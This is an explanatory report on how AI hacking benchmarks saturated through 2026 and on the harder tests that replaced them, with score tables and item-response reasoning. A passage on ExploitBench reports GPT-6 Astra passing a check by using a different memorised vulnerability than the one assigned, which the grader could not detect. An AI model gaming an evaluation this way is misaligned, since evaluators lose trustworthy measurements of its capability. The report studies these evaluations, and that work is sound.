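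Hack The Box, which trains security professionals, concludes that AI makes skilled people faster but doesn't replace them. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the result again in August 2026. The result was nine months old by then, and it can't show whether people were still ahead of the models released since.

A repeat would be hard to arrange, because strong human teams now use AI. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams at the company's 2026 contest for businesses had AI agent accounts. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three the year before. The challenges had also changed, so Hack The Box doesn't attribute the increase to AI alone.

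### Fresh challenges and a little human help

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test at a 24-hour university contest. The 17 challenges were new, and most were slightly harder than those in CSAW, the source of NYU CTF Bench. While the human teams competed, the researchers ran each of four scaffolds with three Claude models.

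The best combination was a proprietary agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For about $96, it solved 12 challenges without help and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place. The same model solved 11 in Claude Code and only 3 in Cybench's original scaffold. Many participants used a chatbot, but vague prompts and missing context often held them back. The agents avoided that problem because they wrote their own prompts and ran their own tools.

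Tang and colleagues then asked the agent's developers to help it with the five challenges it had failed. It solved two of them, which raised its score to 5,700 and put it first. One was a reverse engineering challenge whose program needed a graphical display that the agent's environment lacked. The agent had used up its budget trying to make the program run. A person told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested that it examine more of the program. The first-place score is somewhat inflated, because the developers knew which challenges needed their help.

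By spring 2026, AI was solving most challenges even at some leading contests. Macaulay and colleagues report that language models solved all but one of the binary exploitation challenges in the DiceCTF qualifier, one of the hardest sets on the circuit. The unsolved challenge was a difficult problem involving the Linux kernel. This result matters because the saturated public suites barely tested binary exploitation.

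At Insomni'hack, a team using AI solved 27 of 30 challenges. The other three, none of them an ordinary technical puzzle, involved an eight-gigabyte file that the team's tools couldn't take in, a video game on a physical console, and persuading the organisers in person. But Macaulay and colleagues relied on observation and three interviews, not a controlled comparison, and the results don't show what the models could have done without skilled players directing them.

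### How much of the rise survives

Most of the rise in scores also appears on challenges that models can't have seen. In a rough school-level comparison, Palisade's agent scored 95% on InterCode-CTF, which consists of old picoCTF challenges. Three months after Palisade published that score, Claude solved 32 of 41 new challenges (78%) at picoCTF 2025 and came 297th of 10,460 teams. Contamination may explain some of the gap, but the new set also included expert-level challenges, Palisade allowed up to five attempts, and an Anthropic researcher spent part of the contest copying challenges into a chatbot by hand.

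Sonnet 4.5 shows no visible drop on new challenges. It averaged 60% per attempt on Cybench and, in the best scaffold, solved 71% of the 17 new challenges at the university contest. With so few challenges, the margin of error on the 71% runs from about 47% to 87%, and the two sets differ in difficulty. Even so, a model whose Cybench score came mainly from memory would be unlikely to place second among human teams on new material.

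CTFusion's gap of 8 percentage points suggests how much contamination might matter. For the weaker models it tested, the gap was more than half of their score on reused challenges. It is much smaller than the rise on Cybench from 17.5% to nearly 100%, but later models may have learned from more write-ups than the three CTFusion tested.

Evidence from live contests is thinnest for the models that saturated Cybench. The best documented unaided result on new challenges is from Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and people were usually directing the AI in the 2026 contests. For the strongest models, the better evidence comes from private collections such as AISI's expert tier, which models had almost saturated by mid-2026. Nobody had published write-ups for those challenges, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain much of that progress.

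## What a test at its ceiling can no longer show

Even if a model earned all its flags without cheating, a near-perfect score is a poor measure of how good it is. A test distinguishes two models by the challenges that one solves and the other fails, and when both score near the ceiling, few such challenges remain.

### How the information runs out

Item response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who sat different tests, makes it possible to measure this loss. In its simplest form, each model has an ability θ, each challenge has a difficulty d, and the chance of success p depends only on the difference between them:

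p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

A model whose ability equals a challenge's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The statistical information one attempt provides about the model's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. This is highest when p is 50% and shrinks as success becomes more certain.

| Chance of success | Information per challenge | Challenges needed to match 35 at 50% |
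|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 35 |
| 80% | 0.16 | about 55 |
| 90% | 0.09 | about 97 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | about 884 |

The formula is symmetrical, so a challenge that a model almost never solves provides as little information as one it almost always solves. In 2024, 29 of Cybench's 40 challenges were too hard to separate any of the models tested, and by 2026 nearly all the challenges were too easy to separate the best models.

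Suppose model A's ability is 5 units above the difficulty of every challenge in a suite, and model B's is 7 units above it. A succeeds 99.3% of the time and B 99.9%. With one attempt at each of 35 challenges, A has a 79% chance of solving them all and B a 97% chance, so they will probably tie. If the challenges were 6 units harder, A would solve about 9 of the 35 and B about 26. The same difference in ability would then be clear from their scores.

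Claude Mythos Preview's perfect score on 35 Cybench challenges also doesn't establish its solve rate precisely. If its true solve rate on similar challenges is r, its chance of solving 35 in a row is r^35. That chance is 5% when r is about 92%, so the result shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is above about 92%, and the model could still fail one similar challenge in thirteen. Anthropic ran ten attempts at each challenge, which shows that the model solves those 35 reliably but doesn't add new challenges to the sample. The result sets no lower bound on its solve rate for harder challenges.

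### Why a time horizon needs failures

Time horizons turn scores into a measure in hours, which should keep its meaning when the suite changes. The usual model is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The 80% horizon equals h divided by 4^(1/b), so it is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

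This is the item-response curve again, with the logarithm of task length as the measure of difficulty, and it has the same weakness. Testers estimate h by finding the value that makes the observed results most likely. A larger h makes every success more likely and every failure less likely, so if a model solves every task, the best-fitting h is infinite. Testers can then conclude that the horizon is probably above some minimum, but they can't set an upper limit.

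Estimates of h are also unstable when a model rarely fails. If it succeeds on 99% of twelve-hour tasks, h is 12 × 99^(1/b) hours, which is about 119 hours if the slope b is 2 and about 1,188 hours if b is 1. A suite whose longest task takes twelve hours can't show which slope is right, because testers would need to see how success declines on longer tasks.

### AISI's estimates in May 2026

AISI ran into this problem with the suite of separate tasks that includes its expert tier. For its May 2026 estimates, specialists had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. With an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task for each model, AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 16 minutes.

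AISI then fitted an exponential curve to the results of the best models over time. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. A 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes in a year at the earlier rate and to 94 minutes at the revised rate.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its suite was a poor way to find out because it has only six tasks of eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 had done very well on those six, and Mythos Preview solved all of them in every attempt, even with the token limit.

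Six tasks are very few for this purpose. A model that reliably solves 80% of all tasks of this length and never solves the rest would still have a 26% chance of getting full marks on six chosen at random. The results on shorter tasks add some evidence, but any estimate beyond 12 hours depends on the assumed shape of the curve. According to The Decoder, the scale on AISI's chart runs up to four days, eight times the length of the longest task, and the uncertainty for the two newest models is very wide.

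AISI found that without the token limit, success rates are so high that horizons become impossible to calculate. In item-response terms, the limit lowers the chance of success towards the range where a task provides information. It also lets AISI compare new models with old ones on equal terms.

With a token limit one-fortieth of what AISI allows on its cyber ranges, the result no longer estimates what a model can do when its operator is willing to pay for more. AISI acknowledges that the limit and its simple scaffold both understate ability. They may also understate the pace of progress, since recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did.

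The doubling time before Mythos Preview is more certain. AISI recalculated it with each model left out in turn and got between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research separately estimated a doubling time for hacking of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019. These studies used different tasks and success rates, so their rough agreement is decent evidence that horizons were doubling at least twice a year. It is much less certain how far Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend.

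### Two models that looked equal

The lack of information had practical consequences in spring 2026. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview so capable at hacking that it gave access only to selected partners, who used it to secure important software in an initiative called Project Glasswing. Sceptics concluded that Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe and that the model matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. On AISI's expert tier, for example, the two models' scores were too close to separate.

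Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June and found two reasons why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared to be tied. First, people were comparing different versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training was finished, and its performance was close to GPT-5.5's. The version that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April was much stronger. Second, many of the tests were nearly saturated, so even the April version had little room to outscore GPT-5.5.

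To get around this, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index, the Cyber-ECI. Epoch adapted the method from its general index of AI ability, which uses item response theory to place models and tests on a single scale. A model that solves half of a hard test can then rank above one that solves nearly all of an easy test, and models don't all have to be run on every test. The index includes AISI's four difficulty tiers as separate tests, along with Cybench, InterCode-CTF, several cyber ranges and newer tests in which models write exploits for real software.

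On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos Preview's lead to its results on two new exploit-writing tests (ExploitBench and ExploitGym), AISI's cyber ranges, and an Anthropic test that involves stealing simulated funds from flawed financial programs. Cybench contributed little to the lead because Mythos Preview had already reached the test's ceiling.

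The size of the gap between the two models is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals overlap, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. Combining tests also requires judging each test's true maximum score. ExploitGym's creators estimated that only 60–70% of its vulnerabilities allow the required exploit, so Epoch AI treated 65% as full marks. It found similar results with any maximum of 50% or more.

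Epoch AI's notes on the index also help explain why GPT-5 scored so far below the older o3 on OpenAI's own collection. OpenAI tested o3 and earlier models with one set-up and switched to a "refactored" one from GPT-5 onwards, so Epoch AI treats the results as two separate tests.

An index can't supply information that none of its tests contain. Most of the tests in the Cyber-ECI measure how well a model exploits flaws, and Epoch AI found no unsaturated test of how well models find flaws in source code. It therefore left open how much better Mythos Preview was at finding such flaws.

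Anthropic had the same difficulty with a general index that it adapted from Epoch AI's, covering about 300 models and hundreds of tests. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that most of those tests were too easy for the model, which made the model's position on the index uncertain. Anthropic also used the index to estimate how much faster its models were improving than before, and got results from 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on where it divided the earlier period from the later one.

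### How Anthropic changed its tests

Anthropic reported in February, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, that the model had saturated all of the company's current hacking tests and that it could no longer use them to track progress or learn much about future models.

That was an overstatement. Opus 4.6 had nearly reached the ceiling on Cybench, but it reproduced only 66% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, a test built from past flaws in real software. Mythos Preview scored 83% there two months later, so CyberGym could still measure progress. Opus 4.6 had also failed four of Anthropic's own harder capture-the-flag challenges. But Anthropic also had reason to distrust the scores, because during internal testing its staff had seen the model do things the tests did not capture, including some they had expected only from later models.

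Anthropic changed what it reported over the following months, as the table shows.

| System card | Cybench | Other hacking tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Reported and declared saturated | Anthropic's own CTF challenges, CyberGym |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Reported, but described as no longer informative enough | CyberGym, Firefox exploits |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Dropped | CyberGym, Firefox exploits, ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz |
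| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, second half of 2026 | Not among the tests named in the summary | Firefox exploits, ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and ExploitGym named |

The Firefox test showed a large gap between two models that had scored almost the same on Cybench. In this test, a model must turn known crashes in an old version of the browser's JavaScript engine into a working exploit. In figures that Anthropic published with Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never produced a full exploit in 250 trials, while Mythos Preview did so in 70.8% of them. The two models had scored 96% and 100% on Cybench.

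Replacement tests can saturate quickly too. In May 2026, Mythos Preview had the best ExploitBench score in Anthropic's results, averaging just under 10 points out of 16. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% later that year, Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. It scored 39% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

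### What companies lose when a test fills up

CTF challenges had been most useful to AI companies for ruling out danger. Anthropic said a model would probably need to succeed consistently on binary exploitation challenges, at a minimum, to be of real help in hacking operations. A model that fails them is therefore unlikely to help a skilled attacker much. Passing them doesn't establish that a model would help, because real software is usually more complex, is updated often and resists repeated attempts.

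OpenAI used CTF scores to rule out high risk for o3 and o4-mini. Scores can't rule out high risk for a model that solves every challenge, but they don't prove that the model is dangerous either. One way for a model to reach "Critical", a more serious level in OpenAI's framework, is to develop working zero-day exploits in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. CTF challenges contain deliberately planted flaws, so solving them can't show that a model meets this standard, no matter how many it solves.

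Anthropic's safety policy had no formal threshold for hacking when the company released Opus 4.6, so saturating the tests did not break any rule. The company relied on other evidence, including its staff's attempts to use the model for attacks and a week of testing by CAISI, in which the model helped find previously unknown vulnerabilities. It then added safeguards against misuse. That was a reasonable response, but outsiders can't check a company's internal impressions as easily as a score on a public test.

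### The price of a harder test

By July 2026, people well outside the largest AI companies were complaining too that models had outgrown the tests. Axios quoted a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". David Slater of Armadin called the public hacking tests "useless" and wanted new ones to measure longer attacks in realistic systems, and how much effort and money an attack takes. American federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing the most capable models. The results could inform officials, but if they stay secret, nobody else can use them to compare models.

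Cisco built an internal test for its security models because it had no better way to measure them. "There is a crisis in benchmarking," its chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). He suspected that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the test. That may be true of some public tests, but private ones have become saturated too.

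A harder test can be very expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a "hard mode" of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Canal said that to build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about zero-days at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 35 vulnerabilities, as many as in Anthropic's last Cybench run, would cost $1.75 million to $3.5 million. Each vulnerability would also lose its value for the test once its details became public.

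One AI company told Canal that its model could look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet. That would avoid the purchase price, but the scores would not be comparable, because each model would face different targets and nobody would know how many flaws there were to find.

Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model before its release instead of weeks. They often have to share a single connection that limits how much they can use the model. Ten runs on a cyber range at AISI's limit can use a billion tokens, so such restrictions affect the most informative tests the most. A tester with three days may be tempted to rely on a saturated CTF suite because it is quick to run.

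### Where a full suite is still useful

A suite that is too easy for the best models can still be useful for measuring weaker ones. AISI uses its older tasks to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are behind the leading closed ones. It kept a subset of 70 tasks to compare new results with historical ones. AISI found a four-month gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, and a five-month gap for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which matched Opus 4.5. In 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

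These estimates may slightly understate how far open models trail closed ones. Of the 70 tasks, 43 are in the two lowest tiers, where a strong model can't score much higher than a weaker one. On a 32-step cyber range, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. But AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also repeated the comparison on its full suite of 96 tasks, with 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. The estimated gap of four to five months on separate tasks therefore seems fairly sound, but it doesn't show how far behind open models are on long attacks.

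Cost can also distinguish models whose scores have converged. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI spent $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. The difference was much larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 28 cents. The same budget may therefore pay for many more attacks with one model than with another that has an identical solve rate.

Easy tests are also useful for checking safeguards. If a model can solve nearly every challenge, a low score with its safeguards on must come mostly from refusals or blocked requests. Anthropic made this kind of comparison on CyberGym, which is not quite saturated. Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% of the vulnerabilities without safeguards and 1.0% with them. A test the model usually failed anyway could not have shown such a large effect.

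A saturated suite can also reveal a faulty set-up. If a strong model does badly on Cybench, as in the audit with a median of 36%, the tester should check the set-up before judging the model.

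## Tests on real software

The solver of a CTF challenge knows that someone planted a flaw in a small program and that exploiting it will produce a flag. Real software comes with no such guarantee. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected past vulnerabilities from real projects for *CyberGym*. The median codebase had 387,491 lines in 1,117 files, and the median fix changed seven lines in one file. Programmers introduced these flaws by accident, so some let an attacker take control of the program while others can only crash it. A program may also contain unnoticed flaws, and defences that make a known flaw hard to exploit.

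An attack on real software can involve three tasks. Reproducing a known vulnerability means writing an input that triggers it, usually crashing the program. Exploit development turns the flaw into unauthorised access or control. Discovery means finding a vulnerability that nobody has reported. A zero-day attack requires discovery, but an attacker with a public report can skip it if the target hasn't installed the fix.

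A model can be good at reproducing vulnerabilities but bad at building exploits for them. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced about two-thirds of CyberGym's vulnerabilities in Anthropic's February 2026 results. But when Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested it on building exploits in *ExploitGym*, it succeeded in only 15 of 898 cases.

### Reproducing known vulnerabilities

CyberGym has 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. They come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds huge numbers of random inputs to programs and records the crashes. The model receives the source code from before the fix, a working copy of the program, and a description of the flaw, typically 24 words long. The model must write an input that triggers the flaw.

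The testing software runs this input on the versions of the program from before and after the fix. Both versions include checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. The model succeeds if the old version crashes and the fixed version doesn't, which links the crash to the described flaw. Wang, Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human experts took about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

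The description helps a great deal. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the vulnerabilities with it and 3.5% without it.

The table shows how scores have risen. The GPT-5 result comes from a random subset of 300 cases, and Tech Jacks Solutions, a site that collects these scores, warns against comparing subset results directly with full runs. The two highest scores and the GPT-5.5 score come from Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*.

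| Model | Released | CyberGym score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 17.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | August 2025 | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 66%, later revised to 74% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 81.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version | 2026 | 85.6% |

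Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, although the best scores are still well below 100%. Vague vulnerability descriptions account for about five points of the gap. Epoch AI also thinks the prompt doesn't make it clear enough that only the described vulnerability counts. Anthropic found that leading models crash the program at least 95% of the time when any crash counts. If that holds for Mythos Preview, it lost at least 12 of its 17 missing points by triggering a vulnerability other than the one described.

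Outside a test, a crash that counts as a failure can be more valuable than one that counts as a success. In their own runs, Wang, Shi and colleagues collected 759 inputs that crashed the fixed version of a program, which CyberGym scores as failures. Thirty-five of them also crashed the latest version, and the researchers traced those crashes to nine zero-days that had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days.

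Memorisation is harder to rule out for recent models than for the first ones tested. In 2025, the researchers compared each model's results on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.9% on the older vulnerabilities and 12.5% on the newer ones, while GPT-4.1 scored 9.7% and 5.6%. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with only 88 to 142 newer cases per model, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. The most recent vulnerability in CyberGym dates from April 2025, so the training data of models trained since then may include the public fix for every case.

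A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), covers more of the work by testing whether a model can find a flaw, demonstrate it and write a patch. It uses 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects.

### Attacking web applications

CyberGym gives full credit for a crash, which by itself rarely lets an attacker do more than interrupt service. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) requires an attack with a measurable effect. It contains rebuilt versions of 40 web applications with vulnerabilities that the US government's database listed as critical in May and June 2024. The model gets the address of the running application and a list of eight possible goals, such as reading protected files, changing the database or logging in as the administrator. Achieving any one counts as success, and a program on the server checks for it.

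In one version of the test, the model also receives the public description of the vulnerability. In the other, which the researchers call the zero-day setting, the model has to find the vulnerability on its own. The name is slightly misleading, because all 40 vulnerabilities are public and a model may have read about them in training.

The best agents in the original study solved 13% of the tasks when given the description and five attempts. The scaffold from Cybench solved only one of the 40 tasks. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which lists published scores, gives the best result in the zero-day setting as 8% with one attempt and 10% with five. In February 2026, eleven months after the test came out, OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in the zero-day setting.

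OpenAI used only 34 of the 40 tasks and ran the original version of the test. Auditors had found faults in that version's grading, which the test's makers corrected in later versions. Some of GPT-5.3-Codex's successes might therefore not count under the newer rules, though faulty grading is unlikely to explain most of a rise from 8% to 90%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced that the company had retired CVE-Bench as saturated.

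### Building exploits step by step

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets between causing a crash and gaining full control. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Google invests heavily in protecting V8 and offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws under its rules. The model receives the vulnerable source code, a brief description, the fix and standard debugging tools, and must work out how to trigger the flaw. V8's usual defences stay on, including a sandbox meant to confine any damage to one region of memory.

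Lee and Brumley divided the work into 16 steps in five stages. A program checks each step with random values that change with each run, so a model can't get credit by claiming success or repeating a number it saw earlier. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to a given stage in the best of three runs of up to 300 turns each.

| Stage | Steps | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
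|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 3 | 24 | 27 | 37 |
| Gain some control inside the sandbox | 4 | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| Read or change memory outside it | 5 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Redirect the program or run the attacker's code | 2 | 0 | 1 | 18 |

GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the flaws, compared with 37 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview used 18 of them to run its own code, while GPT-5.5 used none, though it succeeded once when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool. CyberGym only tests whether a model can trigger a flaw, which helps to explain why the two models score only about a point apart on it.

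Scores then rose to the maximum in under four months. OpenAI reported 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Under OpenAI's scoring rule, a model gets full marks for a flaw if it runs its own code in any of five attempts, and otherwise gets partial credit for the share of 16 steps it completed. Astra's 100% therefore means it built at least one working exploit for every flaw.

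OpenAI suspected that Astra's memory of published vulnerabilities had inflated this score. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the assigned vulnerability, so it recalled a different published one and used that. At the top of the ladder, the grader checks whether the attacker's code ran, not which vulnerability allowed it to run.

To reduce the influence of memory, OpenAI assembled 20 V8 vulnerabilities that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on these, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with a looser turn limit. Memory may not explain Astra's whole drop from 100% to 39%. Since 39% of 20 isn't a whole number, the newer score is probably an average over repeated attempts, whereas the older one is the best of five. The newer test also gives no credit for intermediate steps, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 vulnerabilities may not allow the required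 exploit. The newer test is better evidence that Astra was a large improvement over Sol, because both models faced the same vulnerabilities.

### ExploitGym and its uncertain maximum

ExploitGym covers a much wider range of software, with 520 cases from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model receives the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw. It has to extend that input into an exploit that runs code without authorisation and reads a hidden flag. A second model examines the log to check that the exploit used the intended vulnerability. The researchers tested two models as judges on 58 runs they had labelled by hand. One matched their labels on all 58 runs, and the other on 56.

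Wang, Schiller and colleagues gave each model one two-hour attempt at every case, with standard defences turned off. They then turned the defences on and reran only the successful cases.

| Model | Flags captured | Intended vulnerability used | Still successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
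| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Counting only flags captured through the intended vulnerability increases Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 from 8% to 31%. GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags by another route, often because it noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. In a few runs, models dropped the assigned flaw as useless and searched the program for new ones. These captures are arguably as strong evidence of danger as the intended kind, since a real attacker can use any flaw that works.

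Defences blocked most of the exploits, but 29% of Mythos Preview's successes and 18% of GPT-5.5's remained. Both models might have done better with more time. GPT-5.5 ran out of time in 36% of cases, and Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits when the researchers let it run for six hours. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour.

Mythos Preview's 157 successes amount to 17.5% of the suite. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no time limit. Time limits affect comparisons between earlier and later results. GPT-5.5 scored 13.4% in the original study but 26% in OpenAI's later figures, according to Machine Heart.

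Astra's score of 42.4% on ExploitGym is closer to the maximum than it looks, because some of the flaws in the test can't give an attacker control, however skilled the attacker is. The researchers did not limit the test to flaws that someone had already exploited, and many came from automated crash reports. Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum score, which is about 584 cases. Astra solved about 381, or roughly two-thirds of that number.

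This also helps to explain why Astra scored so much higher on ExploitBench, even though OpenAI describes it as the harder of the two because more defences are turned on. All of ExploitBench's flaws are known or strongly suspected to be exploitable, the model sees the fix, and the best of five attempts counts.

### FrontierCyber

All four of these tests start with a vulnerability that someone has already found, but Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a test that usually doesn't. Its challenges use phones, routers, databases, networks and other real products, many in their latest versions and with their normal defences. Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't suggest a line of attack.

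Each challenge has a fixed starting point and goal. On a phone, for example, the model might control an app with no special permissions and have to reach a private file. Irregular hides a secret value, much like a CTF flag, that the model can obtain only by achieving the goal. The model can use any route to the goal. Some challenges use older software versions with known vulnerabilities. Irregular marks these challenges separately because they test exploitation more than discovery.

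Irregular also looks for partial progress. For example, it might install an app with a unique name on a phone and ask the model to attack through the browser, which shouldn't be able to see which apps are installed. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a way past one of the browser's restrictions, even if it never reaches the goal.

Nobody knows the solution in advance, so Irregular has to estimate how hard each challenge will be. It considers how thoroughly experts have examined the product, how many steps an attack is likely to need, and how strong the defences are. It sorts the challenges into four difficulty bands and revises its estimates after seeing what models do.

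Irregular tested two OpenAI models on the same 226 challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). The gap is far larger than on Irregular's Atomic Challenges, where both models scored near the maximum in two of the three areas.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

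The predictions were only partly successful. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge was for these models, so "39% on Hard" is not a measure of expert-level skill.

Both models failed every Elite challenge, but this result is also hard to interpret. Irregular doesn't say how many Elite challenges there were. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, Sol's 34 successes imply at least 195 challenges in the lower three bands, which leaves at most 31 in the Elite band. Some of those may have no solution within the rules. The result is still some evidence of a limit to the models' ability, since Irregular expected these products to be the best protected.

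Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed. One, in a widely used open-source database, let an attacker with network access to the server run code on it. Another was in the JavaScript engine of a common browser. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox for that challenge, so a real attacker would need a second flaw to escape it. Astra also found that, on an up-to-date phone, an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the companies and projects responsible for the software and has withheld the technical details.

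Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts, however, found that Astra, without its safeguards, could use zero-days to run code in hardened browsers and to gain higher privileges on hardened operating systems. OpenAI judged that the model had reached the "Critical" level of its framework. The two accounts may not conflict, because the testers used different targets and set-ups and may have meant different things by "hardened". Outsiders can't tell whether they do while the details remain private.

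Other companies have started similar tests. ZeroPath's *Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026) describes one in which models try to take control of the current versions of six or seven important internet programs, none of which has a known exploit that would allow this. ZeroPath works in software security, so it benefits if customers worry about such attacks.

### Project Glasswing

Evidence about discovery also comes from people who use models to find and fix flaws in their own software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, backed by up to $100 million in model credits. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May.

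The number of serious vulnerabilities in public records has also risen sharply. Epoch AI counted those recorded by 21 notable organisations and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the figures to grow further, because vulnerabilities can take time to appear in public records.

Epoch AI also explains why this isn't proof of a better model. Glasswing paid for extensive searches, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. If organisations spend several times as much looking for flaws, they will find more even with their existing models. AISLE, a security start-up, says that small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. This supports the objection only modestly, because recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large codebase. A fair comparison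 would give an older model and Mythos Preview the same code and budget.

Two groups of developers came to very different conclusions about Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. In curl, a widely used library for transferring data, the model reported one real vulnerability, of low severity, and four false positives. The project's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

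The two judgements are easier to reconcile given how thoroughly curl had already been checked. Experts have audited it more heavily than almost any other codebase, and its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before Glasswing, so Mythos Preview was looking for flaws that those tools had missed. Its poor result could mean that it was no better than the earlier tools, or that curl had few serious flaws left to find. Epoch AI leans towards the view that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages are fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws matter.

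In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models. He objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details others would need to check its claims. He also finds it odd that developers had patched so few of the flaws.

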